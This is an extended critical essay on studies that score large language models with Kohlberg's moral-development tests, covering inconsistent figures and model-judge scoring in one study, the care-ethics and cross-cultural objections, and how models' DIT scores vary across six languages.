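Kasat and colleagues are most troubled by the models' consistency across dilemmas, which they call "near-robotic". They measure it with intraclass correlations, which approach 1 when a model's scores hardly change from one dilemma to another. They report values above 0.90 for every model and say that people typically fall well below 0.60. They argue that a system that responds identically to different problems isn't reasoning about them.

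Kohlberg's theory predicts this kind of consistency, because true stages are supposed to be structured wholes. Critics treat inconsistency in people as evidence against his stages, so it would be odd to treat consistency in models as evidence that they lack stages. But a fixed habit of speech could also produce consistent answers, so the result isn't evidence that models have stages either.

The responses also differed in ways the stage labels don't capture, since a label records only the type of reason given. A chart in the appendix shows that nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley, food and promise dilemmas, but nearly all followed it in the doctor's dilemma. According to the chart's caption, the nature of the dilemma drives the choice, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models ignore it.

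In the appendix, Kasat and colleagues calculate the entropy of each model's stage scores, which measures how evenly the scores spread over the six stages. They take the average of 1.82 bits as a sign of unstable development, so they count both rigidity and instability against the models. The figure also can't be right if the models used mainly two stages, because two stages give at most 1 bit.

### Figures that conflict

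Other numbers don't match either. The percentages in the stage table give a mean of 5.12, but the 13 model means average 5.38. The two should be equal, because each model was supposed to give the same number of answers. Another chart in the appendix shows Stage 4 scores for only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, at about 11 percent each, and almost no scores below Stage 4. That would be less than 2 percent of all answers, compared with 14 percent in the table.

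The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. All 13 means are multiples of 1/18, which suggests that each model received one score for each of 18 combinations of dilemma and prompt. If that score was the most common of three, occasional low-stage answers would have been left out of the means. Either way, between 86 and 98 percent of the scores are postconventional, so the main finding doesn't depend on which figure is correct.

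The comparison with people is less exact than it looks because the human percentages are round numbers with no single source. Kasat and colleagues say they took their baseline from the Moral Machine experiment, and in the appendix they also cite "the broader moral development literature". But the Moral Machine did not measure moral stages. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes it as an experiment to gauge public opinion on what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. The baseline also puts 5 percent of people at Stage 6, which Kohlberg's scorers had stopped assigning.

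The reported differences from this baseline don't agree either. The study measures them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. One caption gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 across the models, but another puts every model above 0.60. Similarly, the text puts every model's consistency across dilemmas above 0.90, while a caption singles out DeepSeek V3.1 as notably low.

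Even with a better baseline, the models' answers would not resemble people's. Stage 5 never became common in Kohlberg's twenty-year study, and no reasonable estimate for adults is close to 86 percent. If the judges scored the models' answers properly, those answers scored far higher than people's usually do.

### Can a language model recognise a stage?

A model judge may give an answer a high stage because of its vocabulary, which Kohlberg told his scorers not to do. Nearly all the answers that the judges put at Stage 6 contained the standard keywords for that stage. This is consistent with the judges relying on keywords but doesn't prove it, since genuine Stage 6 reasoning would probably use some of them too.

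Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their judges have also had alignment training and might respond to impressive language. They reply that the three judges agree and that inflated scoring couldn't explain the consistency across dilemmas. Neither reply is convincing. Their evidence of agreement is each judge's average stage (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35), but judges with the same average can still disagree about most individual answers. And a judge that gave a 5 or 6 to anything mentioning rights or dignity would produce consistently high scores across dilemmas.

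Kasat and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude and Llama as judges on a set of answers that included some from GPT-4o, two Claude models and two Llama models. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), which sorts moral reasoning by a different scheme, used a stricter design in which Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini scored only answers that other models had written. When the judges disagreed, the researchers took the score that went against their own prediction. They also announced in advance a target kappa of at least 0.70.

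Even with precautions, a model judge finds fine distinctions harder than coarse ones. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compares GPT-4.1-mini's classifications of moral verdicts with those of two human raters. With five categories, the kappa between the two humans was 0.59, while the model's kappa with them averaged 0.41. With two categories, the model's agreement with the humans rose to between 0.79 and 0.90. Verdicts aren't stages, but the result suggests that a model judge might be able to tell postconventional answers from the rest yet be unreliable at separating Stage 5 from Stage 6.

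Almost all the differences between the 13 models come from how many answers the judges put at Stage 6 instead of Stage 5. Kohlberg's final scoring manual dropped that distinction. Under it, nearly every model would score close to 5, which would affect the comparison between larger and smaller models.

Two of the models also appear in the teacher study, where humans did the scoring. Qwen3-235B did well in both studies. The model judges gave DeepSeek R1 an average of 5.33, but the nine experts rated its English answers as almost entirely conventional. This comparison doesn't directly test the model judges, because the dilemmas and instructions were different and the split in the teacher study is suspicious. Still, the disagreement is large enough that trained scorers should read a sample of the same answers. Kasat and colleagues also recommend checking their results against human ratings.

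Style might sway human readers too. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* responds to an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, in which people evaluated ten pairs of answers to moral questions, one by an undergraduate and one by ChatGPT-4. It argues that ChatGPT-4 was rated highly because of its style. Scorers using Kohlberg's manual should be less affected by style than ordinary readers, because the manual directs them to the structure of an argument, but it was written for transcripts of people talking.

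### The circularity problem

Kasat and colleagues raise another objection to their own argument. Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what alignment training rewards, so models may score high simply because the scoring and the training favor the same kind of language. If so, a high score doesn't show whether a model reasons well or only sounds as if it does.

They offer two replies. One relies on Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained mainly for programming, which they say received much less moral training than its general-purpose relatives. They report that it uses a sparser moral vocabulary and has a lower average stage, as they would expect if alignment training produces the moral language. But in their figures, its average of 5.33 is lower only than those of its much larger relatives. Qwen3-32B, the general-purpose model closest to it in size, averages 5.00, the lowest of all 13 models.

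They also reply that reasoning and moral language must come from separate kinds of training, because the reasoning models have the highest stage scores but a distinct moral vocabulary. Qwen3-235B's score fits this claim, but DeepSeek R1 scores below DeepSeek V3.1. Elsewhere, they say that the reasoning models' vocabulary largely overlaps with that of the other models once they account for answer length.

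The study doesn't include a model that has only learned to predict text, so it can't show what alignment training added. A model could have picked up the language of rights and human dignity from the many philosophers and judges who have written about them. Kasat and colleagues accept that their evidence for the role of alignment training is only correlational.

### Reasons that don't fit the choice

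The mismatch between the models' reasons and their choices is the best evidence in the study for something like ventriloquism. This evidence comes from comparing two parts of the same answer, so it doesn't depend on how people score and depends less on whether the judges are too generous. Kasat and colleagues also distinguish the mismatch from sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In this study, nobody was pressing the models to change their answers.

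How bad the mismatch is depends on what counts as a lower-stage choice. The study sorts actions into rule-breaking and rule-following, and one of its charts labels the rule-breaking ones "principled". By that standard, a model that tells a patient the truth because she has a right to decide about her own life gives a postconventional reason for a conventional choice. That answer is coherent, because a stage alone doesn't determine which action a consistent reasoner would take.

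Some of the mismatches are therefore probably harmless. The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because all 13 faced the same dilemmas and the researchers coded their choices in the same way. Llama 4 Scout's reasons and choices mismatched more often than DeepSeek R1's, though a model that had more good arguments for obeying rules would show the same pattern. To distinguish these arguments from inconsistent reasoning, someone would have to read the answers and check whether each argument supports its conclusion. For example, if an answer states that the wife's life outweighs any property right and then concludes, without explanation, that Heinz should not steal, the argument does not support the conclusion under any theory of morality.

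Kasat and colleagues propose a more direct test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the correct action. A model that only imitates moral reasoning should argue one way and act the other. Writing the pairs will be the hard part, because researchers would first have to agree on which action is correct, and people disagree about that in the classic dilemmas.

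## The care ethics objection

Every test in Kohlberg's tradition scores reasons about rights, fairness and principles that apply to everyone highest. Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that this scoring reflects a one-sided idea of morality. Kohlberg had built his stages from interviews with boys and put justice at the top. Someone who reasons about relationships, and about what people need from those they depend on, usually scores at Stage 3, along with people who mainly want others to think well of them.

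In *Revisiting “In a Different Voice”* (2018), Gilligan recalls that some of Kohlberg's male students who faced the military draft wouldn't discuss what they planned to do because they didn't want to be hypocrites. They were worried about relationships and emotions as well as principles, and they knew that Kohlberg's scale placed such worries at a lower stage and that they would sound "like women" if they voiced them.

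### Jake and Amy

Gilligan's best-known example is a pair of eleven-year-old classmates she calls Jake and Amy. Gilligan (2005) describes both as bright and articulate in *Images of Relationship*, a reprint of the chapter about them.

Jake thinks Heinz should steal the drug. He says that a life is worth more than money, and that the druggist can make his thousand dollars later from someone else, but Heinz can't get his wife back. He calls the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans" and expects a judge to agree with his solution.

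Amy doesn't think Heinz should steal the drug, but she doesn't think his wife should die either. If Heinz went to jail, his wife might get sicker again and he couldn't get her more of the drug. Amy wants him and the druggist to talk until they find another way. She thinks the druggist should give Heinz the drug and let him pay later. The interviewer kept repeating the questions, and Amy became less and less sure of herself.

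Jake's answers scored between Stages 3 and 4, and Amy's scored a full stage lower, between Stages 2 and 3. Gilligan thinks Kohlberg's scheme misses what Amy is doing. Jake considers whether Heinz should act, while Amy assumes that he must do something and considers whether stealing is the right thing to do.

The score for Amy's remark about jail can depend heavily on the scorer. Her point is that a man in jail can't look after his wife, but a scorer could mistake it for fear of punishment, which is Stage 1. Kohlberg told his scorers to look for the reasoning behind the words, so by his own rule the remark should score higher than that.

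One weakness of Amy's answer is that the druggist in Kohlberg's story has already refused to let Heinz pay later, so her solution has already failed. It is fair to object that only in a made-up story can anyone be certain that more talking won't help, but Amy still never explains what Heinz should do if nobody will help him.

Two children can't show how boys and girls differ in general, and Gilligan writes that she chose them to raise a problem of interpretation. Her wider objection combines three claims: that women score lower than men on Kohlberg's scale, that justice and care are distinct moral orientations, and that care is as mature as justice. These claims need different evidence, and some are better supported than others, though people often treat them as one.

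### Do women score lower?

The idea that women score lower came from Kohlberg's data. In results he published in 1969, women typically scored at Stage 3 and men at Stage 4, according to EBSCO's *Women's psychology according to Carol Gilligan*. Kohlberg himself did not claim a gender difference. The participants were working men and their wives, whose lives probably differed enough to explain the gap.

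Lawrence Walker's *Sex Differences in the Development of Moral Reasoning* (1984) reviewed 108 samples of people who had taken Kohlberg's measures. Most showed no significant difference between the sexes. Where men scored higher, they often had more education or better jobs than the women. Diana Baumrind disputed Walker's conclusion, but results from the DIT support it. In Stephen Thoma's 1986 meta-analysis of 56 samples with more than 6,000 people, women scored slightly higher than men, but sex accounted for less than half of one percent of the variation. Women also score slightly higher in the newer DIT-2 norms.

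Smaller studies suggest that the dilemma can affect moral reasoning more than the sex of the person judging it. Bussey and Maughan, in *Gender differences in moral reasoning*, gave Kohlberg's interview to 40 undergraduates and made the main character a woman for half of them. Men gave lower-stage reasons when they judged from a woman's point of view, though the sample was small and the finding needs replication. Wark, in *The Effects of Sex, Sex-role, and Dilemma*, found no sex difference in moral maturity among 110 undergraduates. But the students reasoned at lower stages about real-life dilemmas than about hypothetical ones, and lower still when the real-life dilemma was personal.

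People may reason less well about those close to them because they have more at stake, or they may reason in a way that suits close relationships but that Kohlberg's scale places at a lower stage. If the second explanation is right, the scale undervalues care in men and women alike, and comparing their scores would not reveal this.

### Two orientations

In Gilligan's account, people thinking about justice ask whose claim is stronger and try to treat people equally, while those thinking about care ask who needs what and try not to abandon anyone.

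Most people consider both justice and care when they reason about moral problems. In *Two Moral Orientations* (1988), Gilligan and Jane Attanucci examined how 80 people described moral conflicts in their own lives. Most raised both, although about two-thirds leaned heavily towards one. John Broughton had already pointed out that the women in Gilligan's earlier interviews often spoke fluently about rights. D. Kay Johnston asked 60 young people how the animals in two of Aesop's fables should settle their disputes. When she then asked for a different solution, many switched from one orientation to the other.

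In *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000), Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde pooled the research on sex differences in moral reasoning. Women used care reasoning more than men by 0.28 standard deviations, and men used justice reasoning more than women by 0.19. If scores follow a bell curve, the average woman used more care reasoning than about 61 percent of men, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Jaffee and Hyde concluded that the evidence doesn't strongly support the claim that mainly women use care reasoning and mainly men use justice reasoning.

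Care and justice seem to be distinct kinds of moral consideration, though people don't seem to divide into two groups according to which they use. The distinction is enough to support Gilligan's complaint about the tests, because the tests score considerations.

### Is care as mature as justice?

Kohlberg could be wrong to rank care below justice even if men and women had the same scores. Walker's review couldn't have exposed such a mistake because it covered studies that used Kohlberg's own measures. Which reasons are better is a philosophical question that can't be answered by counting the men and women who give each kind.

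Kohlberg, Charles Levine and Alexandra Hewer replied to Gilligan in *Moral Stages* (1983). They agreed that she had drawn attention to a part of morality Kohlberg's dilemmas neglected, and they narrowed their description of his stages to stages of justice reasoning. But they denied that care was a separate morality. They thought it mostly concerned special obligations to family, friends and groups, which add to the general duties of justice and presuppose them. For example, a mother owes her child more than she owes a stranger, but she still may not rob the stranger to buy her child a present.

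This reply is strongest where obligations to care conflict. If someone has two sick friends and time to visit only one, caring about both doesn't settle which one to visit. The reply also explains why it is wrong to look after one's friends at everyone else's expense. But if care belongs within a wider theory of morality, that theory should distinguish good reasoning about care from bad, and it should not place the good reasoning at stage 3.

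Gilligan herself distinguished better care from worse. She interviewed 29 women who were deciding whether to have an abortion and described three levels in their thinking. At the lowest, a woman is concerned with her own survival. At the next, she equates goodness with sacrificing herself for others. At the highest, she counts herself among the people she must not hurt and takes responsibility for her choice. The middle level looks a lot like Stage 3, but the highest doesn't, because the woman no longer depends on other people's approval. A scorer who puts every reason about relationships at Stage 3 will miss this difference. Interviews with 29 women about one difficult decision are weak evidence for a general sequence of development, but the distinction between the levels makes sense even if there is no such sequence.

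Later writers mostly stopped basing the case for care ethics on women's psychology. Joan Tronto argued in 1987 that care's defenders should stop linking it to gender and develop it as a moral and political theory. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), she names attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness as the elements of good care, and warns that carers can become parochial. Nel Noddings's *Caring* (1984) goes further by rejecting universal principles as the basis of ethics. For her, caring means close attention to a particular person, and it is complete only when that person receives it.

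Virginia Held, in *The Ethics of Care* (2006), reverses Kohlberg's order by placing justice within a wider network of caring relations. Without care, she argues, no child would survive to become someone with rights. This shows that care is indispensable, but food is indispensable for the same reason, so being indispensable does not make care the foundation of ethics.

Seyla Benhabib's criticism is a bigger problem for Stage 6. She objected that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance can't really take anyone else's point of view, because the veil hides everything that makes one person's situation different from another's. Kohlberg's ideal reasoner trades places with Heinz's wife while knowing almost nothing about her except that she is dying. She might not want her husband to go to prison for her, and Amy at least thinks about what would happen to her if he went to prison.

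These arguments don't prove that care is as mature as justice. But Kohlberg didn't prove that it's less mature either, and every test derived from his interview builds his ranking into its scoring.

### How the DIT scores a loyal friend

Timmy's and Monica's dilemmas show what this means in practice. In *Exploring Large Language Models' Cognitive Moral Development through Defining Issues Test*, another version of their study, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) describe both as conflicts between interpersonal and professional values. The stages given here are guesses based on the wording of the considerations. The chance score on both dilemmas is 33.3.

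Suppose that a respondent cares more about the friend who is getting married than about the software bug, and ranks the considerations in Timmy's story like this:

| Rank | Consideration | Probable stage | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pleasing his friend and showing how much he cares | 3 | 40, personal interests |
| Second | Respecting the wishes and feelings of the person who invited him | 5 | 30, postconventional |
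| Third | Fulfilling his duty as an officiator and a friend | 4 | 20, maintaining norms |
| Fourth | Following his conscience and the values of loyalty and friendship | 6 | 10, postconventional |

Her P-score is 30 + 10 = 40. If she swapped the first and last considerations, it would be 70. By the rule of thumb for people, which nobody has checked for this story, her score would rise from an average adult's to well above the graduate range. She would still be choosing the same four considerations and might still send Timmy to the wedding.

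The DIT doesn't necessarily penalise loyalty. It gives loyalty a high score when it is presented as a moral value and a low score when it is presented as affection for a particular person. The consideration about conscience and friendship also has a counterpart about conscience and honesty, which favours fixing the bug, so respondents on either side can choose a principled-sounding reason.

The score of 40 also depends on how the researchers classified the friend's wishes and feelings. "Respect" for "an individual" sounds like Stage 5, but if they classified it as concern for a friend's feelings, at Stage 3, the P-score would be 10.

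In Monica's case, her friend Aisha asks for the first authorship that Monica has earned. A respondent who is mainly concerned about Aisha might rank her health and well-being first, the harm to their friendship second, both women's reputations third, and any earlier agreement about authorship fourth. Probably only the agreement is postconventional, which makes the P-score 10, lower than the 40 for Timmy's story. The average for the two stories is then 25, which is below chance. If Aisha's well-being is postconventional too, Monica's case scores 50 and the average is 45.

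Classing Aisha's well-being as a personal interest would be odd, since the consideration is whether Monica should put it above her own interests and ambitions. Even more oddly, the only consideration in Monica's list that mentions loyalty is whether she should decide solely by what would make her feel good, "such as satisfying her sense of loyalty". A person who took loyalty seriously would probably reject that description of it, and would then have no other consideration to choose that mentions loyalty.

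Rest's categories add to the problem because his personal-interests schema combines caring answers at Stage 3 with selfish ones at Stage 2, which Kohlberg's interview ranks lower. Khandelwal and colleagues describe a high score on this schema as a sign of "self-centered moral reasoning". Timmy's wish to show his friend that he cares therefore counts toward the same score as his hope of getting gifts at the wedding. On the DIT-2, a respondent who rates such considerations highly also lowers her N2 score, even if she leaves them out of her top four.

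Rest's group could answer that they meant their theory mainly for laws, institutions and cooperation among strangers. This is a reasonable defence of the original dilemma about students occupying a university building, but not of Monica's story, where the conflict is between two friends.

### Care reasoning in models

A model gets a high P-score by choosing impartial considerations, or ones worded impartially, over attachments to particular people. That is often good judgment; most customers, for example, would want Timmy to fix the bug. But the chatbots' scores of around 70 on his story don't show whether they were thinking of the customers, because the loyal respondent could get the same score by swapping two considerations.

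Impartiality may also be easier for a model than for a person. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that people reason about justice from within their own identities, attachments and interests, while a language model represents many social identities without living as any of them. The paper raises the question of whether the model's reasoning is recognisably impartial or just repeats the universalistic language that developers reward in training. Either way, the model has no friend to disappoint when it puts the customers first. A care ethicist could say that it scores well because it doesn't face the conflict that makes the dilemma hard for a person.

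Very little research has looked for care reasoning in models. In *Exploring Large Language Models’ Cognitive Moral Development through Defining Issues Test*, a short comment with the same title as the paper it discusses, Downes raises Gilligan's criticism of Kohlberg but says only that there is work to do. The usual study designs would make care reasoning hard to find. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) made models choose between two options in trolley dilemmas, then classified their reasons as concerned with either outcomes or rules. Amy wouldn't have wanted to accept the choice, and her reasons about keeping people connected don't fit neatly into either category.

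Something similar may have happened when researchers pressed chatbots that had declined to endorse any action in a dilemma. Some could have been avoiding the question, but others might have been proposing a third option, as Amy did.

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* includes a category called Care, from Jonathan Haidt's theory of moral foundations, which covers sensitivity to suffering, kindness and protection. These can extend to distant strangers. Gilligan's care involves responsibility within particular relationships, some of which would come under Haidt's separate category of Loyalty. A model could therefore rank Care first and Loyalty last and still reason nothing like Amy. The paper also cautions that a model may put Care and Fairness first because of its later training, or because universalistic arguments are common in public text.

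Eva Skoe's Ethic of Care Interview, a better instrument designed for people, uses dilemmas about relationships and scores the answers by levels based on Gilligan's. Nobody seems to have published a language model's score on it. Such a score would raise the ventriloquism problem again, since developers also train chatbots to sound warm and supportive. Noddings would have a more basic doubt, because on her account answering an interviewer doesn't count as caring for anyone.

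A simpler experiment would be to ask models what Heinz should do, without mentioning theft, and count how often their answers suggest talking to the druggist again.

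## The cross-cultural objection and scores across languages

Kohlberg built his scale from interviews with American boys. Gilligan objected to the absence of girls, and psychologists working in Africa and Asia objected that he had interviewed only Americans but claimed that people everywhere go through the same stages in the same order. If he was wrong, a high score may show only that a respondent argues like an educated Westerner. A language model can also get a different score when it takes the same test in another language, such as Hindi or Swahili.

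### Is the order the same everywhere?

Harkness, Edwards and Super (1981), in *Social Roles and Moral Reasoning*, write that Kohlberg's claim rests on three premises. The first is that the stages follow one another in a logically necessary order, from simpler to more advanced. The second is that the dilemmas concern issues that arise in every society, such as life, property and authority. The third is that all cultures' value systems share some basic features, such as a distinction between what people want and what is right.

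Kohlberg's theory allows people to stop at any stage, so a society in which nobody reached Stage 5 wouldn't refute it. *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development* takes the usual Kohlbergian position that the sequence is the same in more than 30 societies but the end point varies. To refute the theory, researchers would have to find people who regularly went through the stages in another order, or who developed a mature kind of moral reasoning that his stages leave out. Edwards (1985) raises the more basic question of whether any part of a moral outlook can be taken out of its culture and compared with another. If it can't, no interview could support the theory or count against it.

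John Snarey's 1985 review covered 45 studies in 27 countries. He concluded that the stages up to about Stage 4 could be regarded as universal. Stage 5, including the transition from Stage 4, was extremely rare everywhere, according to the passage quoted in *The Moral Development of the Child*. It appeared in about two-thirds of the groups that included adults, but those groups were mostly urban and middle-class. Harkness and colleagues had already noted that studies of small traditional communities in Kenya, Turkey, the Bahamas and elsewhere found no Stage 5 or 6.

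John Gibbs, Snarey and two colleagues defended a more modest claim of universality in 2007, after reviewing 75 studies in 23 countries. The studies used Gibbs's questionnaire, which asks people why it matters to keep a promise or save a life, without posing a dilemma. *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct* cites the review as evidence that Kohlberg's first four stages may be universal. Gibbs considers Stages 3 and 4 mature, so his version of the theory doesn't depend on everyone progressing toward Stage 5.

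Two large reviews make it hard to dismiss the lower stages as uniquely American. But most of the evidence comes from measures designed around those stages, which detect them more readily than other kinds of moral reasoning. The P-score counts only Stage 5 and 6 considerations, so it depends on the part of the theory with the least cross-cultural support.

### Mistranslated answers

Poor translation could explain some of the apparent differences between cultures. Harkness and Super spent three years in a Kipsigis farming community of 54 households in western Kenya, where they studied 12 men. Harkness interviewed the men through a local interpreter, using versions of Kohlberg's stories adapted to Kenya, and a bilingual student translated the recordings into English.

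When the men discussed what a father should do for his son, they said he must educate him. An American scorer might take this to mean that the father should guide his son and teach him about life. The men meant that he must pay the school fees, which the Kipsigis consider a serious obligation. The two meanings can be scored at different stages, so Edwards explained phrases like this one to the scorers.

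Kohlbergians reply that researchers can fix this problem with care. The two scorers in Kenya worked independently and never differed by more than half a stage. Snarey found good support for the fixed order when researchers had adapted the stories properly and interviewed people in their own language. This seems a fair answer for the interview, where someone can ask what a phrase means, but a questionnaire with a fixed scoring key gives the scorer no chance to ask.

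### Reasons without a stage

Even with a perfect translation, an answer can't be scored properly if the scoring manual has no category for it. One of Snarey's examples is a village leader in Papua New Guinea who said that if nobody helped the husband and he stole, the community had caused the problem. Kohlberg's question is about what the husband should do, but the leader talked about the community's failure to help him.

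*The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* reports that many participants in Chinese societies also gave answers that Kohlberg's standards couldn't score. In Confucian ethics, how people treat their elders is a measure of their moral worth, but Kohlberg's theory has no separate sequence of stages for reasoning about that duty. If researchers leave out the answers they can't score, the rest will make the theory look more universal than it is.

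Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller studied what people in India count as moral. In *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), they compared residents of the temple town of Bhubaneswar with residents of Chicago. One case described a man who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died. The Indians considered this a serious wrong, not just a breach of local custom, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with it.

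Shweder later distinguished three kinds of ethics. The ethic of autonomy concerns harm, rights and individual choice. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development* describes the ethic of community in terms of roles, duties, hierarchy and interdependence, and the ethic of divinity in terms of the sacred and the natural order. On this view, Kohlberg described how one of these ethics develops and mistook it for the whole of morality.

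Elliot Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the Indians and Americans might disagree about facts more than about values. If eating chicken harms the dead father's soul, then a son who eats it hurts his father, and Americans also think it is wrong to hurt one's father. This explains the chicken case well, but it doesn't explain as well the duties of rank and role that people accept without thinking anyone will be harmed.

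Other Kohlbergians accept that categories are missing and want to add them. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, say that postconventional reasoning outside the West includes genuine ethical principles that the manual leaves out, but that the sequence of stages stays the same. The amendment is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any unfamiliar form of mature reasoning could then count as another version of Stage 5. It also doesn't help someone taking the DIT, who can choose only from the considerations on the form.

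### Liberal individualism at the top

Even if researchers translated every answer correctly and gave every kind of reason a stage, they would still have to decide which reasons belong at the top. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* describes Piaget's and Kohlberg's theories as products of a liberal, individualistic view of morality. By Kohlberg's definition, someone at Stage 5 recognises that many values are relative to a group and ranks them below rights that come before any society. A person who thinks that duties come first can fully understand this ranking and still reject it.

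Shweder and Nancy Much interviewed a man in the Indian state of Orissa who argued that a husband must not steal even to save his wife's life, because theft is a sin with consequences in later lives. Kohlberg's scoring classified him as a conventional reasoner. Shweder and Much thought he was reasoning from principles he considered binding on everyone, which is supposed to be a mark of the highest stages. His principles came from a moral order that nobody had agreed to or could change.

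Dora Dien made a related criticism in *A Chinese Perspective on Kohlberg's Theory of Moral Development* (1982). Kohlberg's ideal reasoner is an autonomous individual who weighs a conflict and commits to a choice. In the Confucian tradition, people belong to an orderly whole and should try to preserve harmony within it, so the best response to a conflict is often to reconcile the people involved.

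People also disagree about how much they owe their friends. Miller and David Bersoff (1992) asked Indians and Americans about a man who is bringing the rings to his best friend's wedding when someone steals his wallet. He can get there on time only by taking a stranger's train ticket. Most of the Indians thought he should take it, and most of the Americans thought he shouldn't. The Indians tended to see the duty to a friend as a full moral obligation, while the Americans more often saw it as a personal matter. A scorer who assumes that duties to friends are less than fully moral will probably put the Indians' reasons at Stage 3.

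One reply from Kohlberg's defenders is *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory* (Boyes and Walker, 1988), which concluded that the criteria for a strict stage model hold universally. This supports the sequence of stages but doesn't show that the last stage is the best.

*Moral Development in Culture* challenges the idea that whole cultures are individualist or duty-based. People in every society care about both autonomy and interdependence, and those at the bottom of a hierarchy often resent it. A Hindu widow who wants to eat fish, in a community that forbids it, might welcome an appeal to rights that come before custom. I think the best argument for keeping something like Stage 5 near the top of the scale is that it gives people a way to criticise their own community. But that argument doesn't show that a person who speaks of duties reasons less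 well than one who speaks of rights.

The Kenyan study suggests that the scale can detect differences in moral reasoning within a community, but that its upper stages may not suit every community. Six of the 12 men were leaders whom neighbours often asked to help settle disputes, and in five of the six matched pairs the leader scored higher than his counterpart. Both groups gave nearly the same verdicts, so the scores reflected a difference in reasoning that fits the men's reputations. But all 12 men reasoned at Stages 2 to 4. Their community settles disputes mainly by restoring peace between neighbours rather than by upholding an abstract principle of justice. Edwards argued that the upper stages match the ways complex societies resolve conflicts, and an elder in a village of 54 households may have little use for them.

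### One test in six languages

Tanmay and colleagues gave their nine dilemmas to models only in English. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues extended this work to Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, testing ChatGPT, Llama2-Chat and GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced these, so the results are now mainly of historical and methodological interest.

The researchers translated the dilemmas with Google's software and asked native speakers to check the translations. The speakers suggested changing only a word or two per dilemma. The researchers also used Google's software to translate the models' replies back into English, then took the verdicts and rankings from the English versions. They had to drop Arabic because two of the models' answers ran past the length limit, and they couldn't test Llama2-Chat in Hindi for a similar reason.

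| P-score | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.1 | 48.9 | 55.7 |
| Spanish | 51.2 | 40.7 | 54.1 |
| Russian | 42.3 | 40.6 | 53.3 |
| Chinese | 45.3 | 36.2 | 49.4 |
| Swahili | 39.1 | 30.3 | 47.4 |
| Hindi | 25.6 | not tested | 42.4 |

Ranking at random would give an average score of 30.6. GPT-4 scored above 40 in every language, within or above the range for average adults, while Llama2-Chat in Swahili and ChatGPT in Hindi did no better than chance. If ChatGPT's scores were a person's, they might suggest adult moral reasoning in English but a schoolchild's in Hindi.

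### Why the Hindi scores are low

ChatGPT's low Hindi score is partly due to an averaging error. The results table has no Hindi score for the prisoner's story, and the average counts the missing score as zero. The average over the other eight dilemmas is 28.8, compared with 51.5 in English and 31.3 for random ranking. The English study avoided this error with PaLM-2, which skipped the same story.

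The remaining Hindi scores seem to come from very few answers. ChatGPT's Hindi score for the student protest is exactly 44.00, which can't be an average over all 48 versions of the dilemma. Each answer scores a multiple of 10, so the nearest possible averages are 43.96 and 44.17. Five of the eight Hindi scores are exact multiples of 10, as one would expect if only a few answers were usable. The most striking number in the study may therefore be based on very little data.

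GPT-4's Hindi results look more solid, although its 58.80 on the Newspaper dilemma implies only 25 usable answers. Its score still fell by 13 points from English to Hindi. The original dilemmas account for most of that drop, as these averages from the published figures show:

| GPT-4's P-score | Five original dilemmas | Four new dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| English | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Spanish | 49.8 | 59.5 |
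| Russian | 48.2 | 59.6 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 56.1 |
| Swahili | 42.9 | 53.0 |
| Hindi | 35.2 | 51.4 |

GPT-4 scored 20 points lower in Hindi than in English on the original dilemmas, but only 4 points lower on the new ones. In Spanish, Russian and Chinese, it scored lower than in English on the original dilemmas but slightly higher on the new ones. A general decline in moral reasoning should have lowered both sets of scores.

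Rest's cryptic items may be hard to translate, because a native speaker could confirm that a sentence has the right meaning without noticing that it no longer carries the hint. The new items are more explicit, so they would lose less in translation. The pattern would also appear if GPT-4 had memorised English discussions of the original dilemmas and couldn't use them as well in other languages. Across the three models, the biggest differences between languages were on Heinz, the most widely discussed dilemma, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

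Khandelwal and colleagues point to weaker language skills, since models train on much less Hindi and Swahili than English. Llama2-Chat even replied in English to some Swahili and Chinese prompts. Weak language skills probably explain part of the decline, but they can't explain all of it. Both models that took the test in Hindi did worse in it than in Swahili, although the researchers class Hindi as having more resources. Translating the replies back into English probably affected the scores less, because the ranking is mostly a list of numbers.

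A model could also have absorbed different values from Hindi text. If so, the effect should be clearest in Rajesh's dilemma, which is set in northern India and centers on religious custom. But GPT-4 scored 42.6 on it in Hindi and 41.2 in English, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. ChatGPT's score fell from 61.5 in English to 20 in Hindi, but the Hindi score is one of those that seem to come from a handful of answers.

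None of this suggests that a model is less morally mature in Hindi. It has the same parameters in every language, and it would probably score near chance if it had trouble understanding the items. People's moral judgments also vary with language. Albert Costa and colleagues (2014) found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. That doesn't mean they changed stages of development when they switched languages. The scores are even weaker evidence about Hindi speakers, who didn't take the test.

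### Different verdicts in Russian

The models' verdicts also varied by language, and overall the Russian ones differed most from the rest. GPT-4's verdicts were the most consistent, but its Russian and English verdicts still often differed. Its Russian P-score was only about 2 points below its English score, so its verdict on what someone should do could change without much change in the level of the reasons it ranked highest.

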